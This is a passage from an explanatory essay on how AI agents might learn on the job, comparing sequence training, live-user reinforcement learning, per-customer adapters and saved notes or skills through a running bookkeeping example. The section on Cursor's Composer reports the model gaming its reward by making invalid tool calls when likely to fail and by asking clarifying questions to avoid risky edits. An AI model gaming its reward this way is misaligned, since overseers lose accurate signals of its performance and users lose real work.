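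Training contributed less to its record on machine-learning competitions. The untrained base model won medals in 29% of them. Giving it documents of general advice raised this to 41%, and adding task-specific advice and more rounds raised it to 68%. Training then raised it to 82%. Written guidance and extra rounds account for 39 of the 53 points gained, and training for the other 14. Amodei could fairly count the 39 points as support for his view too, since they came partly from putting the right text in the context window. But somebody had to prepare that text, and people who favour saved notes and skills would say that an agent should learn to do this work.

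### Sequences of tasks without a reset

Most training environments return to a clean state before every attempt, unlike a firm's computers. *No Reset: Evaluating and Training Persistent Agents on Task Sequences* (2026), by Romain Froger and colleagues, addresses this difference. Voss (2026) reports in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* that they turned two existing benchmarks into sequences in which the conversation, memory, files and effects of earlier actions all carry forward. The benchmarks were SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, and Gaia2, which simulates applications such as email, calendars and shopping. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) explains that new messages and events reach the agent in Gaia2 while it is still working, so it may have to change course.

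Agents that did well on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable on sequences of tasks. Froger and colleagues' remedy, Seq-RL, trains the agent on whole sequences so that it can learn how its early actions constrain later ones. For example, if the agent leaves a file in the wrong folder during the first task, it might lose its reward on the fourth. Voss reports that this training made agents more reliable, even on kinds of task they hadn't trained on, but gives no scores for either result.

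*SWE-Residual* (2026) gave three agents programming tasks they had completed from a clean start, but with earlier work already in place. The agents failed between 62% and 81% of the time, though some of those failures would also have happened on a second clean attempt, because agents don't succeed at the same task every time. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), agents doing long data analyses took 4.3 fewer steps per request late in the work than early on. They relied on what they had already built and checked less, which suggests one way that old errors survive.

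The training result has a parallel in robotics. *CRONOS* (2026) compared the usual way of training robot-control models, which resets the scene between tasks, with training that doesn't reset it. Each model was then tested on four tasks in a row. On the first task, the two training methods produced about the same success rate. On the second, one model succeeded 40% of the time after training without resets and 26% after the usual training. By the fourth task, that model's success rate was nearly twice as high after training without resets as after the usual training, and another model's was nearly three times as high.

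An agent can become more reliable in long sessions without learning from them, though. For example, an agent might complete 60% of tasks from a clean start and 50% in a running session. If sequence training raises the second figure to 58%, the agent becomes much more useful, but its earlier work still slightly lowers its success rate, so the gain from experience is negative. Voss's account of Seq-RL is compatible with either a negative or a positive gain.

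Connect the Dots, a related framework from Yanxi Chen and six co-authors (2026), trains for the gain more directly. The model alternates between solving a task and updating its own context about the environment. Reinforcement learning covers the whole sequence, so the model can be rewarded for an update that helps with a later task. Such training could in principle reward the accounts agent for keeping the freight rule, which compaction training does not do.

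### Work that can't be replayed

The training cycle needs many identical copies of the same starting point, and Patel's main objection is that labs can't get them for much valuable work. He calls a task "grindable" if a lab can attempt it thousands of times against a simulator that resets, and argues that this matters as much as whether anyone can check the result. His evidence is that models have learned to use ordinary websites and applications more slowly than they learned to program, although it is easy to check whether an order went through. A lab can give a thousand agents the same code repository, but Amazon will block a thousand agents sent through its checkout. Patel acknowledges other causes, such as a shortage of good visual training data. He also accepts that labs can build imitation shops and inboxes, which should get cheaper as AI writes more of the code. But he doesn't see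 how anyone could build an environment that teaches a model to win elections as well as Lyndon Johnson did.

Robotics researchers ran into a physical version of this problem years ago. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues pointed out in *Persistent Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula* that real robots need special equipment or a human helper to put everything back after each trial.

One reply is to reuse records of past work. Google's Dream-RSI, which Shivam describes in *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge*, turns the history of an agent's search for a solution into a "replay simulator". Researchers can then test a new search strategy against the recorded choices and outcomes without running the agent again. This makes sense when the agent has already tried thousands of candidate solutions, because the record contains many branches. The record of an election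 contains only one branch, so it can't show what would have happened if the candidate had given a speech he decided against.

Amodei's argument suggests a different reply, that a lab doesn't need to replay every job. He said that models already generalise substantially from tasks with checkable results to tasks without them, although he still had doubts about work such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. AREX-2 scored better on research after extra practice in programming, which is the kind of transfer he means. But a lab can replay research questions too, so this result doesn't show whether practice in simulators would produce a good campaign manager. Patel calls that an open question, and the whole view probably depends on it. The import firm doesn't need to wait for an answer, because bookkeeping is fairly easy to simulate.

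### From short tasks to long ones

Asked why models get worse when their context is very long, Amodei said that developers may train a model at one length and then serve it at a longer one. Patel takes this as a hint that training on short tasks doesn't carry over to long ones, which would weaken Amodei's case. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into the remark. He probably is, a little, because Amodei was talking about the amount of text, and a simple task can involve a lot of text.

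Some of the experiments support Patel's view. When Li and colleagues trained GLM-4.7-Flash with ordinary reinforcement learning in a single context window, its success rate on software problems rose from 47.3% to 52.5%. With compaction on, the trained model scored 48.2%, worse than the 50.5% it had scored with compaction before the training. The larger GLM-4.5-Air did improve under compaction after the same kind of training, so this doesn't happen with every model. The robots in CRONOS also looked equally good until they had to do a second task.

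The natural reply is to train on long tasks, as developers have begun to do. *KLong* (2026), for instance, trains agents for work too long to fit in the context window and includes experiments that take a long time to run. This should help, but each attempt uses more computing, so, as Patel suggested to Amodei, the same computing budget covers fewer attempts. The records behind AREX-2 cover hours of work, and a six-month job is a hundred or more times longer. Either developers will have to give agents much longer practice, or skills learned over hours will have to carry over to work that lasts months.

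### When the session ends

Patel also objects that losing an agent's lessons along with its context window is wasteful. He estimates that a lab uses 30% to 50% of its computing power to serve users, and none of that work improves the model. He wants the lessons to go back into the weights, which is the next view to consider.

A defender of long context can answer that the session doesn't have to end. The agent could start April's work with all of March's conversation in context, including the bookkeeper's correction. On one benchmark, agents that simply kept their history in context did better than purpose-built memory systems. But the firm would have to pay for the model to process that history, which would also contain the agent's old mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that such mistakes make new ones more likely.

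Alternatively, developers can train agents to save what they will need. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) gives agents a persistent folder and, in one set of tasks, has them shop over six sessions. The environment deletes the conversation after each session, but later purchases depend on the customer's requirements and the agent's earlier purchases, so the agent has to write these down. All six sessions belong to one task, which makes this closer to resuming unfinished work than to doing April's accounts better than March's. If the method extends to new tasks, the agent will save the freight rule in a file. Amodei could easily accept that, because the skill of keeping good files would still come from training, but the agent would then rely on those files as well as its context window.

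## The case for updating a model's weights from deployment

Patel wants to update the model itself with what the accounts agent learns. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, he called the lack of on-the-job learning a "huge huge problem" for AI in an earlier post, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, gives his reasons. The most informative data appear only when a model is in use. He compares a model trained only in simulators to a genius graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship. In-context learning can pick up such lessons, but the stored context can't keep growing with every job and every user. Putting a lesson into the weights also forces the model to compress it, which Patel thinks helps the model generalise.

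Patel supports his second point with figures for Llama 3 70B, an open model. The model stores about 320 kilobytes of calculations for each token it reads in its context. Training leaves about 0.075 bits per token in the weights (70 billion 16-bit numbers divided among 15 trillion tokens), some 35 million times less. At 320 kilobytes each, the 26 million tokens of six months' work would fill about 8 terabytes for a single customer. Patel acknowledges that engineers already have ways to shrink this store, so the argument is about storage costs, which may fall.

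Patel's point about compression is weaker. His evidence is that people learn by distilling experience into intuitions, and that some people with near-perfect recall of random tables struggle with abstractions. But written notes compress experience too. Patel answers that nobody could learn the saxophone by reading notes left by the last beginner. That seems right for the saxophone, but the freight rule fits in one sentence, so a written note could convey it.

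He also concedes that changing weights takes far more examples than learning in context. The products that learn in use therefore learn the same thing from all their users. Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit in the programming tool Cursor, handles over 400 million requests a day, while one bookkeeper's correction provides very little data.

The remedy he discusses most is *on-policy self-distillation*. After a long session, the same model can be run in two versions, one with the session in its context and one without. The version without the session attempts a task. For each token it writes, the training software compares the probabilities that the two versions assign, then adjusts the weights to bring the probabilities of the version without the session closer to those of the version with it. This needs no outside score and gives a training signal at every token, whereas ordinary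 reinforcement learning may give only one for the whole task. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which the developer extracts lessons from records of deployed work, trains them into the weights, releases the new model and repeats the process.

Patel's more speculative idea is "dreaming", in which a model builds a simulation of the work it has encountered and practises in it. EfficientZero, a game-playing program, did something like this with Atari games. After two hours with an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a human novice who had played for the same time, because it rehearsed dozens of imagined games for each real step. Simulating an import firm accurately would be much harder than simulating an Atari game.

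### Streams of experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement-learning researchers, had made a broader case a year earlier in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that human-written data are running out as a source of progress, and that agents should learn from their own *streams* of experience lasting months or years. The rewards should be *grounded*, meaning they come from an action's consequences, such as profits, exam results or a user's resting heart rate. If experts instead judge each action in advance, the agent can't discover strategies that the experts undervalue. Users would still choose the goal, and the system would use their satisfaction to adjust how it combines these measurements into a reward.

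This essay differs from Patel's on whether an agent must update its weights, though people often group the two together. Silver and Sutton write in a footnote that adaptation may happen "by any means", and they give in-context learning as an example. An agent that never changed its weights could therefore fit their account.

They also differ on what the agent should learn from. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 a user will work with an agent for a week and then give it a thumbs up, after which the base model absorbs what the agent learned. Silver and Sutton distrust judgements made before the results are known, such as the finance director approving the March accounts before the freight bill arrives. Self-distillation is also limited from their point of view, because it can only pass on what the model has already worked out in context. They want agents to discover things that nobody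 has worked out, which takes trial and error.

Their main example is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. AlphaProof is better evidence for practice in simulators than for learning on the job, because a proof checker can be rerun without limit, whereas an agent working in a firm can't repeat a financial year.

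### Retraining on logged work

The simplest way to use deployment data is to log conversations, select the useful ones and train the next version on them. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 generations of chat models for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, trained this way on a mix of internal and public traffic. In week-long comparisons with live users, seven of eight new models increased engagement, by as much as 19.4% on one measure. The share of instructions the models followed also rose, from 59.2% to 84.8%. Instruction following matters more than engagement for an accounts agent, since people can chat longer with a model without getting better work from it.

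A medical assistant with thousands of daily users improves through a similar loop. It asks about symptoms before recommending an over-the-counter medicine. Its developers periodically look for cases it handled badly, recalibrate the reward model, and retrain (*Grounded in Reality*, 2025).

Choosing which logs to train on rewards the behaviour in them. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) points out that when users' reactions determine which logs are kept, the next model in effect trains on a reward that nobody wrote down and that developers may find hard to control.

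### Reinforcement learning from live users

Cursor has gone further with Composer, its programming model. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version.
2. A data pipeline turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. The training software adjusts all the model's weights.
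4. Cursor runs its test suites to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

Speed matters because the data should come from the same model that is being trained, and old data would make an already noisy signal less reliable. Live comparisons for Composer 1.5 showed modest gains with real users. The model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

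Composer also learned to game the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader. Composer learned to avoid a bad score by making invalid requests when it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Later, Composer began putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

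Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than with a simulator, because people who need working code will complain. This only works if users can see the failure. Training on everyone's usage together also wouldn't teach the model the freight rule, because one firm's habit would have little effect among billions of tokens. Cursor says it is exploring versions tailored to particular organisations.

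### Training data that a model writes itself

A model may learn little from training on the raw record of what happened. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) taught a model to rewrite new information into better training material. In the inner loop of their system, SEAL, the model reads a passage, lists the passage's implications and trains on that list. In the outer loop, the researchers test the updated model on questions about the passage, without showing it the passage, and use reinforcement learning to favour the kinds of rewriting that led to better answers.

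The 7-billion-parameter base model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage itself raised accuracy only to 33.5%. Implications that the model wrote before the outer loop had trained it raised accuracy to 39.7%, and those it wrote afterwards raised it to 47.0%. Implications written by the much larger GPT-4.1 led to slightly lower accuracy, 46.3%.

For the accounts agent, the passage might be the bookkeeper's correction, and one implication might be that March's profit needs an estimate of freight not yet billed. But SEAL learns how to write such material from passages that come with test questions, and the corrections a working agent receives don't come with any. Each candidate rewriting also took 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate, because scoring it meant training and testing a model. Evaluating five candidates for each of 50 passages, over two rounds, would take four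 to six hours if done one at a time.

### A small addition for each customer

A vendor can also freeze the shared model and train a small *adapter* for each customer. With LoRA, the usual kind, the model computes with *W* + *BA*, where *W* is a large frozen table of weights and *BA* is the product of two thin trained tables. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter, whose tables are 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, adds 65,536, or about 0.4% as many.

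*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) compared an adapter to saved notes and programs, using puzzles that require working out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A model worked through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules, so the same rules came back with new grids. Every wrong answer and every worked example it requested counted against a budget, and a failure counted as using the full budget. The researchers then froze the system and measured how much less of the budget it used than a copy that had kept nothing.

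On 100 puzzles with unfamiliar rules, Qwen3.5-9B with a trained adapter saved 29%, while notes and programs made no measurable saving. It solved about 50 of the puzzles, up from 18 before training. This is the kind of generalisation Patel hopes for. However, the adapter learned by imitating a stronger model that had expert guidance, and part of the improvement came from learning to use the harness. An agent in a small firm usually has no stronger model to imitate, and the researchers' attempts to train without one, using reinforcement learning and self-distillation, did not succeed.

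### Forgetting and the loss of plasticity

A model uses the same weights for many tasks, so training on a new task can damage performance on old ones. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. When Zweiger and colleagues had SEAL learn one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined.

Developers can limit forgetting by checking each update before accepting it. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate to SEAL that measures the damage from a proposed update, then accepts it, scales it down or rejects it. Developers can also mix old examples into new training. Patel argues that reinforcement learning changes the model only as much as the result requires, and he expects self-distillation to share this advantage. Some studies find that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than imitation, but Lenton and colleagues also cite one that found severe forgetting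 over a sequence of tasks. If the updates are confined to an adapter, the original model's weights stay unchanged.

A network can also become worse at learning anything new, which is a separate problem from forgetting old skills. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* by training image classifiers to tell one pair of categories apart, then another pair, and so on. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse, even though the tasks hadn't become harder. Many units in such networks had become inactive, and randomly resetting a few little-used units at every step preserved the ability to learn.

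Those networks were small and were not language models. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same problem in language models of 5 million to 314 million parameters. They repeatedly trained each model on a cycle of eight languages, with 5 billion tokens per language, and after each cycle tested how efficiently a copy could learn Vietnamese. Every model eventually learned it less efficiently. The decline came later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than model size.

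This is unlikely to happen to one firm's adapter. The 83-million-parameter model began to decline only after seven cycles, or 280 billion tokens. At a million tokens a week, the import firm would need more than 5,000 years to produce that much text, and the vendor could start a fresh adapter at any time. A shared model that trains on billions of tokens every five hours might reach the same total within weeks, although a much larger model should be able to train on more tokens before it declines.

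### Late results and misleading thanks

Composer usually gets a user's response within an hour, but the accounts agent may wait a month for feedback, and a campaign manager may wait a year. Silver and Sutton propose handling these delays with a *value function*, which estimates how well things will eventually turn out from the present situation. After each step, the training software compares the new estimate, plus any reward just received, with the old one. If the estimated chance of correct accounts falls from 80% to 30% when the agent leaves out the freight, the software immediately attributes the drop to that step.

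This works well in games, where the value function can learn from millions of finished matches. A firm finishes its accounts only twelve times a year, so an agent doing that work has far fewer outcomes to learn from. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a complete result. Self-distillation avoids waiting for the outcome, but a person or a system must then decide whether the agent's conclusions during the session were right.

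Users' reactions are an unreliable guide to whether an attempt succeeded. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) had small models do 30 simulated tasks a day and trained their adapters each night on attempts that a judge had accepted. It included 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year. When the model judged its own work, it improved and then got worse. When a separate model judged users' reactions, an early version mistook polite thanks for success, and three of five runs collapsed. For two weeks, a more careful version kept four of five runs close to the results of training on true outcomes. By day 60, however, its models were no better than those that judged themselves, even though their training data was still clean.

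In the customer-service tasks, customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed the records correctly. Although the judge read their reactions accurately, 80% of the lessons it accepted came from failures for which customers had thanked the agent. The finance director is in much the same position when he thanks the agent for a neat report that omits the freight. A vendor that trained the model on his thanks would make the error more persistent.

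### Private data and repeated testing

A shared model that learns from every firm might reveal one firm's prices or salaries to another. Lenton and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but their benchmark doesn't measure it. Separate adapters reduce the risk, and Kongsilp chose models small enough to train on a user's own device, so the data never has to leave it. But separate adapters lose the benefit of learning from several users. In the puzzle experiment, an adapter that learned from one user saved 29% on unfamiliar puzzles and one that learned from two saved 40%, though learning from four brought no further improvement.

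Privacy aside, a lesson learned from one customer may be wrong for others. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) addresses this by inferring which changes a user's reply supports and when each should apply. A vendor might share the habit of checking for unbilled costs across customers but keep what the model learned about one firm's three-week freight delay in that firm's adapter.

Frequent updates also make testing harder. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, warns that many methods for evaluating and aligning models assume a single model that stays the same. Cursor deals with this by automating its tests and running them in every cycle. This is practical for one shared model, but a vendor that updated a separate model for each of 1,000 customers every night would have 365,000 versions to test in a year. Automated tests also catch only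 the problems that somebody thought to test for. Cursor noticed the fall in Composer's editing by monitoring it. Whether rules should restrict such frequent changes is a separate dispute.

### When the weights need to change

In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington and colleagues (2026) asked which kinds of change in the world require changing a model's weights and which a system can handle with text outside the model. They gave eight methods the same sequences of training stages, mostly using the Qwen3-8B model, and tested the results on earlier and later stages. Two methods rewrote the model's instructions, four changed its weights through imitation or reinforcement learning, and two compressed context into small components or temporary weight changes.

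| What changed | Rewritten instructions | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|
| The subject: tool use, then finance, then biology | Learned finance quickly, then lost most of the gain | Training that stayed close to the previous model ended at or above its starting score on all three |
| Facts on Wikipedia, month by month | Learned the most new facts, but did worse on unchanged ones | Reinforcement learning gained without that loss; staying close to the previous model damaged unchanged facts |
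| Share prices after annual reports, 2015 to 2020 | Did badly on later years | Staying close to the previous model helped on later years; reinforcement learning did worse |
| An email application, altered by the agent's own actions | Raised success at every length of task | Imitating a stronger agent also raised success at every length |

The compression methods disturbed the model less but generally added little new ability. Harrington and colleagues conclude that no method suits every kind of change, and that rewriting instructions is not enough in most settings they tested.

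Several details make the answer less decisive. In the share-price test, the method that reached about 62% on later years stayed near 50%, or chance, on the years it had already seen. That is odd if it had learned a lasting pattern. The email test used a 32-billion-parameter model for written guidance and an 8-billion-parameter model for weight updates, so it can't show which approach is better. Rewritten instructions probably harmed answers about unchanged facts because they were included with every question. A harness that fetched a note only when it was relevant might avoid this, but none of the eight methods worked that way. The weight-changing methods had hundreds of correct answers or a stronger agent to learn from.

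The freight rule is most like the changed facts, where learning from written instructions was fastest. Becoming a better bookkeeper is more like learning a new subject, so the case for changing weights is stronger there. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) sensibly proposes testing whether any method that changes weights retains more of a long project than a system that simply writes things down. The adapter in the puzzle experiment passed a version of this test on unfamiliar rules, but on familiar ones it saved 57%, less than the 65% saved by a library of stored programs.

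## The case for learning through saved notes, skills and tools

The library of stored programs that did best on familiar puzzles is an example of a different approach, in which the agent saves what it learns as text or code and the model's weights stay fixed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe the advantages of this approach in *Agentic Context Engineering*. A saved lesson takes effect as soon as the model reads it, usually costs less than a training run, and can work with more than one model. People can also read saved lessons, so an expert can delete only those that are wrong or outdated, and a company can remove someone's personal data when the law requires it.

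Portability matters to the import firm because a saved note about freight will still work if the vendor replaces its model, whereas an adapter trained for the old model will be useless.

Learning this way adds modestly to the cost of running an agent. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that a system called *ReasoningBank* increased the tokens used per web task by 4.3%, from about 50,800 to 53,100. The agent used slightly fewer tokens because it needed fewer steps with the lessons, but judging each attempt and writing the lessons used more tokens than this saved. Long notes also cost money every time the model reads them, though less than their length suggests, because vendors charge less for text that their computers have recently processed. In a test by Zhang and colleagues with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of the input qualified for this discount, which cut the input bill by 82.6%.

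### From one task to the next

Systems of this kind run some version of the same loop, though many skip a step:

1. Act: the agent attempts a task, and the harness keeps a log.
2. Judge: a person, a program or a model decides whether the attempt succeeded.
3. Extract: a model turns the log and the verdict into a short lesson.
4. Check: a person or a model compares the lesson with other evidence, or tries it out.
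5. Store: the harness saves the lesson where a later run can find it.
6. Retrieve: when a new task begins, the harness or the agent looks for relevant lessons and loads them into the context window.
7. Revise or delete: the agent, or a person, changes the lesson when new results contradict it.

Suppose the accounts agent closes March without including the freight cost, and the bookkeeper corrects it. Her correction shows that the work was wrong, which completes the judging step. The model then extracts a lesson: "The shipping company bills about three weeks after delivery. At month end, list deliveries that have no freight bill and estimate the cost." Before saving the lesson, the harness can test it by estimating the freight for January and February deliveries and comparing the estimates with the bills, which have already arrived. At the end of April, the agent retrieves the note and includes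 the freight. The agent can adjust its estimating method when the real bill comes in May, and it can replace the note if the firm changes shipping companies.

Now suppose the bookkeeper is on holiday. The finance director thanks the agent for a clear report, so the judging step counts March as a success. From the log, the model extracts the lesson "The accounts are complete once every payment has a matching invoice." Nothing in March's log contradicts this lesson, so it would pass a check against that log alone. In April the agent retrieves the note and stops looking for missing costs even earlier than it would have without it. It also enters March's freight bill as an April cost. If deliveries are steady, April's profit then looks about right, the director thanks the agent again, and two apparent successes support the false lesson. The error may stay hidden until a month with unusually large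 deliveries.

The firm did receive evidence that the lesson was false, in an April bill for March deliveries. A check covering both months together could have found it.

The agent could also save the lesson as a script. The model may overlook or misread a written note, but a script does the same thing on every run, and the harness can test it on old ledgers. The bookkeeper would probably find a script harder to read, though.

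### How the designs differ

*ReasoningBank* and Zhang and colleagues' ACE system are research designs. Anthropic sells developers a comparable service as part of Claude Managed Agents, its platform for running agents. The service combines memory, which Anthropic introduced in *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, with "dreaming", a scheduled job in which a model rereads old sessions and reorganises the notes. Anthropic announced dreaming on May 6, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). Patel used the same word for practice in an imagined workplace, but Anthropic's dreaming involves no simulation or training.

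| Step | ReasoningBank | ACE | Anthropic's memory and dreaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | The agent's own model labels each attempt a success or a failure | A model uses correct answers if it has them, and otherwise signals such as error messages | Developers can add a separate grader |
| Extract | Up to three lessons per attempt | One model role draws lessons and another turns them into short entries | The agent writes notes as it works; dreaming looks for patterns across sessions |
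| Check | None | A model can refine a lesson over several rounds | Dreaming compares notes with the session logs |
| Store | Adds every lesson to the collection | Ordinary code merges new entries and removes near-duplicates | Text files, with a saved version for every change |
| Retrieve | Lessons from the most similar past task | The whole collection, or "playbook" | The agent opens the files it wants |
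| Revise or delete | Never | Edits single entries and counts how often each helped or harmed | Dreaming builds a new store; people can edit or delete files |

*ReasoningBank* prompts for general lessons that don't depend on a particular website or request, so it would be more likely to save "look for costs that suppliers haven't billed yet" than the shipping company's three-week delay. In one test, a shopper asked for the date of their first purchase. Without memory, the agent looked only at a table of recent orders and gave the wrong date, but with a lesson from earlier work it went through the full history and found the right one. Across 684 web tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 48.8% of the time with *ReasoningBank* and 40.5% without it.

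Lessons from failure contributed to this. On the shopping tasks, the success rate was 46.5% when Ouyang and colleagues saved lessons only from successful attempts and 49.7% when they included failures. A rival system that stores successful routines dropped from 44.4% to 42.2% when they gave it failures as well, because a failed attempt is useful as a warning but harmful as a routine to follow. Ouyang and colleagues also had the agent attempt each task five times and compare the attempts before writing its lessons, which helps to separate the steps that worked from incidental ones. A randomly chosen attempt then succeeded 53.0% of the time.

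ACE is designed to prevent what Zhang and colleagues call *context collapse*. Some earlier systems asked a model to rewrite all its notes after every task. In one run, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent was getting 66.7% of its tasks right. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes. ACE therefore adds or edits individual entries instead of rewriting the whole collection, and ordinary code merges the changes. After each task, the model also marks which entries helped and which misled it. But the false lesson about matched payments would have been marked only as helpful, because the marks depend on the same mistaken verdict.

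Anthropic's version relies more on ordinary files. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the agent uses its usual tools to read and edit notes in a folder. Every change creates a version that nobody can alter, so a developer can trace a bad note to the session that produced it and restore the old text. Anthropic may delete old versions after 30 days, but it always keeps recent versions of notes still in use. A firm that discovered a false lesson at its year-end audit might need its own copies to see how the note had changed. Developers can also make a folder read-only, for instance to stop an agent from editing the firm's accounting policies.

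Agents write these notes one session at a time, so over many sessions the folder fills with duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries. Dreaming is meant to clean it up. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a dream takes an existing memory store and the logs of up to 100 past sessions, and produces a new store with duplicates merged, outdated entries replaced and new patterns added. A dream usually finishes in minutes to tens of minutes.

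This is the wholesale rewriting that Zhang and colleagues warn about. As a safeguard, a dream never changes the old store, so a developer can compare the old and new stores and discard the new one. But Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) explains that a developer can also let dreaming update the memory automatically. Nobody may then notice that something useful has been lost.

Microsoft separates kinds of lesson more sharply. Its PlugMem research project turns old interactions into facts and skills. For the import firm, a fact might be the shipping company's billing delay, and a skill might be how to estimate freight. A related feature in Microsoft's agent service looks through past work for successful methods, wasted effort and missing steps, then writes procedures with instructions on when to use them. Shivam reports that Microsoft found an improvement of about 5% on two benchmarks.

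### PILOT: saving lessons while the work is still going on

These systems mostly learn from a run after it is over, too late to help that run. *PILOT in the Loop* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes PILOT, which adds a supervisor that stays connected to the worker agent. The supervisor and the worker are copies of the same unchanged model with separate context windows. The worker's window fills with commands, output and failed attempts, while the supervisor's holds the goal and recent events.

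The worker can send a progress report and carry on, or ask a question and wait for the answer. The supervisor can queue advice for the worker's next turn or stop the worker. It can also save a skill or note during the run, and any worker that starts afterwards will load it, even one working on the same task.

In one run, a worker had to write a program that could beat five others in the game CoreWars. It spent over twenty minutes adjusting a design that kept producing ties. The supervisor told it to stop, find a published program and test that against the actual opponents. The worker did so and met every target. In another run, the supervisor noticed that a worker's code for splitting a calculation across several processors added a term once per processor instead of once in total.

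Xiao and colleagues first tested PILOT with no saved experience. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it completed 71.9% of the 89 tasks with the model GLM-5.1 and 71.3% with Kimi-K2.6. Pi, the single-agent harness that PILOT extends, completed 65.7% and 66.9% with the same models. PILOT also came first in three of four comparisons on two sets of software problems, and scored 2.2 points below Pi in the other.

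They then tested whether saved lessons add to this. The agents repeated the same 89 tasks for 20 rounds after the initial one, saving skills and notes as they went. The agents never saw their scores. After each round, the benchmark's checking program determined which runs had succeeded, and the harness kept only the lessons from those runs.

| | GLM-5.1 | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in the initial round | 66.3% | 68.5% |
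| Best success rate in any round | 80.9% | 80.9% |
| Gain in points | 14.6 | 12.4 |
| Saved skills, start to end | 62 to 83 | 50 to 81 |
| Output tokens per task, early to late rounds | 28,500 to 16,300 | 41,900 to 22,100 |
| Reduction in output tokens | 42.9% | 47.4% |

These gains show that PILOT improves at tasks it has already seen. The agent's instructions were to save exactly one skill per task, name it after the task, and record the precise commands that had worked, so that a later run could "replay" the approach. By the end, the agents had nearly as many skills as tasks. This is closer to repeating the same task 21 times than to finishing one task and moving on to a similar new one.

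Each gain also compares the best of many rounds with a single starting round, which favours lucky results. The gains shrink to 9.0 and 9.6 points when measured from PILOT's higher scores in the earlier test without saved experience. But luck probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. Pi and another harness, OpenCode, started with the same skills and received the same instructions, yet their best rounds with GLM-5.1 were only 2.3 and 7.9 points above their starting scores. The drop in output tokens is more convincing because it compares averages over several rounds, although it doesn't count the tokens used to read a growing library.

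It is harder to tell which part of PILOT produced the gains, because Xiao and colleagues ran no ablations that removed one component at a time. The closest substitutes are the test without saved experience, the comparison with Pi and OpenCode, and a hand count of the successful runs in the first test that the supervisor had clearly rescued. These rescues made up 2.3% of successes with GLM-5.1 and 10.6% with Kimi-K2.6, and none were on easy tasks. For GLM-5.1, they account for less than 2 percentage points of PILOT's overall success rate, while its lead over Pi was 6.2 points. Most of that lead must have come from something else, perhaps dividing the work between two context windows, or chance.

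A supervisor would help only a little with the freight. It runs on the same model as the worker, so unless it sees the delivery dates and draws the right conclusion from them, it will approve the same incomplete accounts.

### What customers report

Businesses that use Anthropic's memory report much larger improvements. In Anthropic's announcements, the retailer Rakuten reports 97% fewer first-pass errors, and Wisedocs, which checks documents, reports 30% faster verification. The legal AI company Harvey reported that its agents' completion rate rose about sixfold in its own tests of dreaming. These are customers' claims in a vendor's marketing, and the announcements don't include the number of tasks or the baseline.

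Harvey's agents must have been completing at most about 17% of the tasks before the sixfold rise, because a completion rate can't exceed 100%. Harvey mentions that the agents learned workarounds for particular file types. If one file type had been blocking most of the tasks, a single saved workaround could have produced a very large gain, as the freight rule does for the accounts.

### False lessons that persist

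The most obvious objection to saved notes is that a false note can do more damage than no note, because the agent acts on it again and again. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), a study of the company's own agents, gives an example, which Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes in detail. Claude was playing the video game Pokémon Red and had to cross a cave from west to east. It used a building near the western entrance as a landmark but wrote in its notes that the building was on the eastern side, so whenever it left the building, it believed it had already crossed. It fell off the same ledge three times, walked back to the previous town and never reached the next city.

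The researchers then ran dreaming on the same notes. The model compared them with the word-for-word log of the session, found the mistake and corrected it. With the corrected notes, Claude went straight back into the cave and reached the city in just under 2,000 steps.

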